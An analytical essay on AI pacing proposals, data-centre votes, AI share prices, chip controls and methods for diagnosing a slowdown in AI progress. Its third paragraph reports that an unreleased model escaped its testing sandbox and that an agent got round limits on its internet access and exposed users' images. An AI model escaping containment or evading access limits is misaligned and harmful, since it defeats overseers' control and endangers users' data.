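At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators working inside each company. The law would also make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly stronger model to improve later ones.

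Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

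OpenAI's restraint followed incidents with its models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment used for testing. OpenAI later disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (凤凰网, 2026), citing TechCrunch, reported that one agent had got round limits on its internet access and exposed users' images.

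OpenAI still intends to build more capable systems, but its *People must remain in control of the future*, published hours after Amodei's second essay, calls for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits would rise as confidence in safety measures grew. Developers would agree on them together and would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

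OpenAI did not say who would enforce the limits, and it has no good way to measure them yet. It suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses much of what models gain from reasoning at length. A cap based on perplexity could therefore do little to limit those gains, which have been the fastest recent source of progress.

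### Are the steps too small?

Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the group's model to estimate how much different waits would delay two milestones: the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait as AI took over its research, the first would come about two weeks later and the second about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges.

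The six-week delay in pre-training had the smallest effect, pushing back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the postponed run can start with better methods. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a chosen level of capability are developed, and by that definition the six-week delay achieves very little pacing.

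The mathematician Häggström (2026) made a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If six more generations of models remain before Anthropic loses control of its AI, waiting 14 days for each would delay that loss of control by 84 days. This is more generous than Lifland's estimate because it assumes that progress stops during each wait, whereas researchers can keep working with the previous model. Häggström still found the offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless.

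The critics are right by Amodei's own standard, because he wanted an extra year or two and even the wait he proposes for the law would delay either milestone by less than half a year. He argues that six weeks is a lot in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair account of what Anthropic is risking, but the critics are concerned with how much time everyone else gains.

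They also disagree about how much time is needed. Lifland thinks it will take many years to make superintelligent AI safe, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research soon and seek an international agreement. Häggström thinks a company on course for catastrophe should stop whatever its rivals do. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

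None of the voluntary steps would be visible in capability data. If time horizons double every seven months, a two-week delay leaves them only about 4% below trend, far less than the uncertainty about any single model's horizon. Such a delay would not explain a clear slowdown in 2027.

### Do calls for slowing serve commercial ends?

Critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in the sense of seeking rules that would hurt its competitors more than itself. Some of the circumstances give grounds for suspicion. Amodei's second essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. In September, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. OpenAI was then so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises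 it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

Slowing down together could also save developers money. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) describes the race to train new models as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company spends enormous sums because its rivals do. An agreement to train fewer models would free them all from the dilemma. Competitors can't normally make such agreements, but *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wants an antitrust waiver that would let them.

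Other demands fit the suspicion less well. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite.

The six-week delay is the easiest claim to test. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pre-training and would have spent the next weeks refining those models anyway. Anthropic's internal schedule from before the decision would show this, as would the usual gap between its earlier runs. If that gap is two months, a six-week pause means little. Records of computing power would show whether the chips reserved for the run went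 to safety research, to other training or to paying customers. The independent evaluators now working inside Anthropic could check all of this, if their access is as broad as the company says.

A second test, which will take longer, is whether a company keeps waiting after a rival releases a stronger model. Restraint is weak evidence of sincerity when the company gives up nothing by it. Knowing which rules a company lobbies for would also help, since limits on only the most capable models mainly restrict the leaders, while expensive paperwork for everyone is hardest for small competitors to afford.

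A developer's motive for restraint matters to a forecaster because it affects how long the restraint will last. A developer that pauses because it is short of chips will resume when the chips arrive, whatever its safety tests show.

### Votes against data centres

On 3 November, voters in 40 of 41 local contests favoured limiting data centres (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and refused to rezone land for data centres in several places. But nine of the 40 results had no legal force, including all seven in Illinois.

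Ohio held 21 of the votes on data centre measures. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that several Ohio towns banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, which still rules out any large AI site. A developer blocked by one town can try another, but a state ban would be much harder to avoid. In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

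Analysts' estimates of the damage vary because they measure different things. MacCarthy and Klaus cite an estimate that 41% of planned capacity is in states that support a pause. Analysts at the bank UBS thought pauses could put about 30% of the capacity due in 2028 at risk, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Dan Ives, a usually optimistic technology analyst, expected developers to abandon at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the United States. The first two figures cover capacity that could be affected, so Ives's is the closest to a forecast of actual losses.

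Even if the UBS figure is right, growth would slow but not stop. If American capacity would otherwise double in 2028, losing 30% of the additions would reduce that year's growth to 70% and lengthen the doubling time from 12 months to almost 16. Losing 10% would lengthen it to 13 months. Progress in AI capabilities would probably slow by a similar proportion somewhat later, if capabilities kept growing in step with computing power.

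Some of the lost capacity may also move abroad. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, as saying that every hyperscaler was now considering whether to build outside the United States. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Companies can also finish sites that already have permits. For both reasons, the votes should have little effect on models released before 2028.

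Some data centres will go unbuilt for reasons other than voter opposition. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment are limiting growth. Planned projects in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what local grids can now support. If a town bans a project that could not have got electricity before 2030, the ban changes nothing until then. Shepherd's *AI infrastructure spending to top $2 trillion next year* (2026) reports that memory prices are also rising, which makes each server more expensive.

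### Why did AI shares fall in November?

Two days after the election, AI shares fell sharply, and most reports blamed the result. Democrats had won both houses of Congress. KSL's *Massive tech sell-off wipes $2.5 trillion from the stock market* emphasises that they had also won the governorship of Texas, where companies plan many data centres. Investors feared that Democrats would delay construction.

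MacCarthy and Klaus reject this account. They point out that AI shares were already falling in October, and they blame a growing recognition that AI would not earn enough to justify the investment. The research firm Gartner (2026) had estimated that the owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover announced spending, financing costs and a 12% return, but it expected revenue of no more than $3.6 trillion (Hong, 2026, *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*). This gap is too large to dismiss, though it may overstate the eventual losses because data centres finished in 2029 or 2030 will keep earning revenue afterwards.

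The order of events helps test the two explanations. Most of the daily price changes below come from *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026).

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late summer | US interest rates rise, which makes borrowing harder for smaller data-centre companies |
| 6 October | The Nasdaq Composite share index reaches a record |
| 14 October | Gartner publishes its warning about revenue |
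| Later in October | CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, falls 17% |
| 3 November | Voters back limits on data centres, and Democrats win Congress |
| 4 November | The broad S&P 500 index rises 1.6%, but Vistra falls 14% and Vertiv 13% |
| 5 November | Asian markets fall overnight, then the Nasdaq falls about 5% and Nvidia about 9% |

*Sources: Reuters, Gartner, MacCarthy and Klaus, Gioino.*

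MacCarthy and Klaus are largely right about the smaller data-centre companies. By 5 November, CoreWeave had lost at least half its value since 6 October, but it fell only about 18% in the two days after the election, so it must have lost nearly 40% before that. The Nasdaq, by contrast, was only about 5% below its record when trading opened on 5 November, and it fell about another 5% that day.

The share price moves on 4 November support the explanation that investors feared restrictions. Vistra sells electricity and Vertiv makes power and cooling equipment, so both would lose business quickly if states stopped data-centre construction. Nvidia fell only 3%, and some of the large companies that pay for the data centres rose. If investors had suddenly lost faith in AI revenue, those companies should have fallen too.

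Neither explanation fits the general fall on 5 November very well, because the votes were two days old by then and Gartner's warning was three weeks old. Some news was fresh, including Powell McCormick's remark that building in the United States would become harder. Weak results from technology companies also contributed, with Qualcomm and Arm each losing about 11%.

Investors may have expected the restrictions before 3 November, since all six local votes on data centres earlier in the year had gone against the industry. That would weaken the argument from October's falls. But the rally on 4 November suggests that most investors had not expected a disaster, and rising interest rates explain much of the trouble at companies that borrow heavily.

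Weak expected revenue and expensive borrowing probably caused most of October's decline, and fear of restrictions probably set off November's. The causes also reinforced each other, because a year's delay in construction does the most harm to a company with large debts and uncertain income. MacCarthy and Klaus therefore go too far when they attribute the November crash mainly to overinvestment.

Share prices affect AI only if they change what companies build. So far the expected change is modest. Ives still predicted that large technology companies would spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, but he now thought their spending growth would peak that year instead of in 2028 or 2029. Shepherd reported on 16 November that total AI infrastructure spending would exceed $2 trillion in 2027. The hyperscalers can pay for much of this from their profits, but companies like CoreWeave depend on lenders.

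Weak customer demand could be a longer-lasting limit. MacCarthy and Klaus argue that existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses. They report that spending on Fable 5, Anthropic's largest and most expensive model at the time, had levelled off at about 11% of revenue from the company's tools. If customers don't want to pay for the strongest models, developers will find it harder to finance the next ones, even where nobody objects to data centres.

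### Chips for Chinese developers

Chinese developers can't freely import the best American chips, but they had been renting them in data centres abroad. Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November, advanced chips need a licence if the data centre using them supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

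Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The effect could be smaller because the government may grant some licences.

A longer gap would not prove that the chip rule was working. American companies have also been trying to stop distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of a stronger one, and that could slow Moonshot too. A longer gap also doesn't always mean slower progress, because each new model might be a bigger improvement.

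Amodei supports three further bills on chip controls, according to Mowshowitz. The bills fit the argument for pacing, since he thinks American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones and a longer lead would let them wait longer. They would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so his support for them isn't conclusive evidence of his motives.

### Models that stay private

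Withholding a finished model slows public progress but not necessarily private progress, because the company's researchers can still use the model. Delaying training also holds back what the company itself can do. Press reports sometimes confuse the two. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) at first describes Anthropic as holding off the release of its next model, when the company had put off training it.

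Withholding finished models makes the public trend look slower only if the wait before release gets longer. Suppose private models improve steadily and developers release each model two months after finishing it. The public trend is then two months late but just as steep. If the wait grows from two months to eight over the course of a year, the public sees only six months of progress in that year, half the real pace. When developers release the backlog, the public trend jumps, and outsiders could easily mistake the jump for a breakthrough.

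A law that covered only commercial releases would have the same weakness. Amodei's proposal would let the government block internal training and use as well. Anthropic's 14-day wait also restricts internal research, but no other developer has announced a similar wait so far.

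## How would one diagnose an AI slowdown?

Suppose that in 2027 the time horizons of AI agents grow much more slowly than they did in 2026. Several causes could be at work at once, so it makes sense to measure the ones that leave good records and see how much of the slowdown is left over. That gives the eight signs a working order:

1. Confirm the slowdown on several tests that the best models neither pass nor fail completely.
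2. Add unreleased models wherever there is evidence about them.
3. Subtract the effect of slower growth in computing power, which is a use of input-adjusted progress.
4. Subtract deliberate delays, using the timing of each one.
5. Compare companies and countries that work under different rules, along with any exempt uses and any rule that a government has lifted.
6. Judge what remains, using stated limits, the division of costs and what insiders do with their money and careers.

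Step 6 depends on the earlier steps, because any mistake in them ends up in the remainder left for step 6. People may be tempted to start there because they mostly want to know whether AI has reached a technical ceiling.

### Is the slowdown real?

The length of task that AI can handle depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's tasks. It is two or three times shorter on randomly chosen work inside AI companies than on METR's tasks.

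Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger gap, using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from test scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models at the start of September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies that the internal figure was about 12 minutes. Yet that month OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Both can be true, because an agent that completes some tidy three-day tasks may still fail at many short, messy ones.

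A flat line on one kind of task is weak evidence of a slowdown. METR has started to test tasks that need judgement, but some of the results are too low to show a trend. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR, and its staff considered none of them useful. Scores are of little use for measuring the pace of progress when every model fails a test or every model passes it.

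An apparent slowdown can also come from measuring AI progress by how long tasks take people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty climbs steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a model that improves at a constant pace will advance quickly at first and then seem to slow down.

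Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every measure of AI capability has an uneven scale, so whether AI is "hitting the wall" depends on the measure. It helps to check whether measures with different scales agree, and to compare progress with forecasts written down beforehand.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared AI progress with *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid progress. They found that measured progress was about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. But Epoch AI found that most of its measures had sped up since 2024. Anyone who claims a slowdown should therefore say which baseline they mean, such as a forecast or AI's own past pace.

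Frequent model releases can also be mistaken for faster progress, so Epoch AI repeated its analysis with scores filled in for the days between releases. A company that released fewer models could similarly look as if it were stalling.

Unreleased models are harder to include, and METR's latest capability update, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers only public ones. METR's study of Anthropic gives a rough idea of how much this omission matters. On the study's graph, dprkay noticed two unreleased models whose scores differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points from those of public models with the same dates. That is about three weeks of progress at the current rate. If the gap stayed that small during a slowdown, secrecy would explain very little of the slowdown.

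### A worked example

Suppose the time horizon grew by 3 doublings in one year and only 1.2 in the next. Suppose also that in the second year, growth in computing power fell by a third and developers halted work for six weeks.

If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, it should also have fallen by a third:

3 × (1 − 1/3) = 2.0

Slower compute growth therefore explains 1.0 of the lost 1.8 doublings. The halt took 6 weeks out of 52:

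2.0 × 46/52 ≈ 1.77

That explains another 0.23. Actual growth was 0.57 below the prediction, so 32% of the loss remains unexplained.

The six weeks count in full only if research stopped along with training. If developers had only postponed a pre-training run, the delay would be two or three days by Lifland's estimate, and the unexplained part would rise to about 0.79 doublings, or 44%. The compute figure should also count all the chips developers had, including idle ones. Otherwise the halt lowers both numbers, and the analyst subtracts it twice.

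A bigger uncertainty is how much compute matters. In the version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes human researchers, about 90% of horizon growth depends on compute. Tadepalli borrows a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If software and larger training runs each supply half of all progress, and research labour has been growing as fast as compute, then about 73% of horizon growth depends on compute.

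| Share of horizon growth that moves with compute | Predicted doublings | Unexplained doublings | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.77 | 0.57 | 32% |
| 90% | 1.86 | 0.66 | 37% |
| 73% | 2.01 | 0.81 | 45% |
| 50% | 2.21 | 1.01 | 56% |

An analyst who thinks compute matters less will therefore find more evidence of a capability limit in exactly the same data.

Attributing the slowdown to compute also doesn't explain why compute growth fell. Suppose local bans on data centres caused half of the compute shortfall and a lack of power equipment caused the other half. The bans and the halt then account for 0.73 of the 1.8 lost doublings, a blocked share of 41%. This assumes that the unexplained loss would still be 0.57 doublings without the bans and the halt. If the unknown cause instead removes a fixed proportion of the growth that would otherwise occur, lifting the restrictions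 recovers less, and the blocked share is 28%.

### Why the remainder isn't proof of a ceiling

The unexplained 0.57 doublings is small compared with the measurement error. The interval Cotra reported for Claude Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings. Even if errors were independent, it would take about 20 such models at each end of the year to measure growth to within 0.57 doublings. METR's newer, longer tasks should help, but a single pair of models will not be enough to tell whether the unexplained 0.57 is more than measurement error.

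Factors outside the calculation may also have changed. METR examined hiring, data and algorithms as well as training compute as possible causes of Anthropic's acceleration, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). A slowdown in any of these would add to the remainder. So would the end of the one-off boost from reinforcement learning, which *METR Time Horizons* predicted.

The delay between new chips and finished models can cause errors in either direction. If chip deliveries slowed this autumn, most of the effect will appear next year, and subtracting it now will make the remainder too small. If deliveries slowed last autumn, the calculation may miss the effect and make the remainder too large.

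The case for a technical ceiling gets much stronger if the part of the slowdown that social causes don't explain lasts a second year and appears at companies that use different methods. It would also help to see what happens when one of them greatly increases its compute. Job moves are evidence too, especially if experienced researchers leave well-paid work on scaling to look for a different approach. A proof that the current method must fail, like the one for single-layer neural networks, would be stronger evidence than any of these, though it would apply only to that method.

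### Three patterns and the forecasts that follow

In the first pattern, *all the leading companies slow down while chips, staff and spending keep growing*. Once the analyst has ruled out faulty tests and deliberate restraint, a technical ceiling is the best explanation. The forecast should extend the slower rate but leave some chance of a sudden recovery, especially if another method already works. If the rate falls from 3 doublings a year to 1.2, an eightfold increase in the time horizon takes two and a half years instead of one.

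In the second case, *only the companies under a particular rule slow down*. For example, American developers might have to wait 90 days before using new models in research, while developers elsewhere do not. If only the Americans slow down, the rule is probably responsible, and their progress depends on how long the rule lasts. The forecast for the best AI in the world should change less than the forecast for American AI, because other developers carry on.

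Blocked technologies seldom return quickly to their old trend, but a blocked AI company might recover faster than a reactor builder because it could adopt methods its rivals had already proved. Comparing regulated companies with unregulated rivals could mislead if the regulated companies are also the leaders. The rivals may have been training on the leaders' outputs, in which case they would close the gap for a while and then slow down too. An analyst who looked only after that would see every company slowing and might mistake the blockage for a technical ceiling.

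In the third pattern, *capability keeps growing while adoption stalls*. Test scores rise, but customers don't buy much more. The cause could be economic, if the models cost too much or fail too often, or it could be rules on their use. Looking at uses exempt from those rules helps to separate the two. If programmers keep buying more AI while hospitals and banks don't, rules in medicine and finance are a plausible cause. Weak demand everywhere suggests price or reliability.

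The forecast here is that capability will grow at nearly its old rate for a year or two, then slow as investors lose patience. Forecasters using some methods would misread this pattern. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use AI companies' revenue as one alternative to the time horizon for predicting when AI will automate programming. If customers stopped buying while models kept improving, revenue would falsely suggest that capability was slowing. Their preferred alternative, how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, should be less vulnerable to this error.

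### How AI differs from the historical cases

People can copy an AI model over the internet, unlike a reactor. This makes *differences between jurisdictions* and *exempt uses* weaker evidence, because a restricted company can rent chips abroad, imitate a rival's outputs or steal its model. The restriction may then seem harmless even though it has held back everything the company does for itself.

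Very few organisations hold the data, too. Montgomery and Quirk could study reactors through order books and licensing records, which many outsiders could check. METR needed Anthropic's cooperation, and Anthropic said that its redactions were meant to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". AI Impacts points out that a nuclear plant is recognisable early in construction, while a data centre that trains AI may be hard to tell from one that updates a search engine. All this weakens *input-adjusted progress* and the *division of cost growth by cause*. Full access would not solve everything, since METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

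Unlike Concorde, AI can speed up the research that improves it. This makes *input-adjusted progress* harder to calculate and *what follows when a restriction ends* a less reliable sign. If this year's models help to build next year's, a halt in 2027 leaves researchers with worse tools in 2028 than they would otherwise have had. Growth could stay low after the halt ends, and people could wrongly conclude that the halt hadn't caused the slowdown.

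Restrictions on building nuclear reactors also slowed the development of better ones. But AI Impacts thought AI developers might be able to make progress towards dangerous AI with little deployment, though it was very uncertain. If so, weak sales or a ban on public use would slow AI less than similar obstacles slowed nuclear power, at least while investors kept funding development.

The last difference is that success may lead developers to hold back. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra, a company reaches it when overall progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

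Suppose several companies slow down whenever their models reach some dangerous level. They would all stall at about the same capability, in different countries, with plenty of chips. This looks like the first pattern, so *differences between jurisdictions* become weaker evidence. *Timing* becomes weaker evidence too, because the restraint would begin only after models had improved, and a slowdown after a burst of progress might also mean that a method had run out. Insiders' investments also become harder to interpret, since a company may spend less on capabilities because its last model worked too well. Published thresholds help, as long as outsiders learn when a company crosses one.

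### Records to keep now

Some of this evidence will be impossible to reconstruct later. A second report titled OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from November, is a useful template. It covers inputs such as the use of AI agents and how researchers spend their time, and outputs such as experiments and scores on OpenAI's version of the Epoch index. A later diagnosis would also need:

- the dates when each frontier model finished training, entered internal use and reached the public, with scores on a fixed set of tests
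- the chips available each month, and how the company divided them between pre-training, reinforcement learning, experiments and customers
- training schedules from before any pause, and what the chips did during it
- working copies of old models, to run on harder tests when these exist
- refused permits and chip licences, with the earliest date each site could have had power

The schedules are most useful for judging restraint, while the old models are most useful for measuring progress. A 2027 model's low score on a new test can't show whether progress has slowed unless models from 2025 and 2026 are run on the same test.

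Companies will object that such records would help their competitors. They could deposit the records every month with an independent evaluator, who would publish them after a couple of years, when most of the technical detail would be out of date. Monthly deposits would also stop a company from choosing its evidence once it knew which explanation suited it. The archive would be an attractive target for thieves, so old models should probably stay with the company under an agreement not to delete them. Naam hopes that companies will compete to publish more and notes that Google seems to be following OpenAI. But competition may not be enough, because companies with embarrassing numbers have the least reason to take part.

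### Forecasts with separate conditions

An AI forecast can fail because the technology was harder than expected or because people chose to slow it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Because of that condition, if governments halt AI research next spring and no such system appears, the forecast will not have been tested.

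A reader who wants an overall probability has to add a view about politics, and preferably one about compute. The numbers in this example are invented:

| What happens in 2027 | Chance of this | Chance that the AI arrives by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| No long deliberate delay, and compute grows as planned | 65% | 70% |
| No long deliberate delay, but compute falls short | 15% | 50% |
| A deliberate delay of more than 30 days | 20% | 25% |

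The overall chance is 0.65 × 70% + 0.15 × 50% + 0.20 × 25%, or 58%. Someone with the same technical views who thinks a long delay is 50% likely rather than 20%, and reduces the probabilities in the other two rows proportionally, gets 46%. The two people disagree only about politics, but if they published just the totals, they might end up arguing about algorithms.

The forecast should put a number on "substantial." Lifland expects a 60-to-90-day wait to cause a two-month delay, and even that could move an arrival from November 2027 to January 2028 and determine whether the forecast came true. The forecast should also name someone to judge whether a delay took place.

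The technical side is in some respects less certain than the politics. The methods in the November update give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and that spread of about 16 months is far longer than the delay from any waiting period now under discussion. The February date comes from running the group's model many times and keeping only the runs in which AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model gave such a speed-up less than a 4% chance. A model that gave such low odds to what then happened may be wrong in other ways, and Lifland and colleagues could not reach strong conclusions about why its forecast was off.

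The forecast's largest single source of evidence was METR's study of Anthropic, so it also has the unstated condition that METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration is roughly right. If Tadepalli is correct that the share is below half, the dates should probably be later even if nobody slows down.

At the end of 2027, only one row of the table will apply, and only that row should be scored. If compute grew as planned, there was no long delay and the AI still didn't arrive, a forecaster who had given that row 70% should lower their technical estimate for 2028. If there was a long delay, they should mostly keep their technical estimate and reconsider their 20%.
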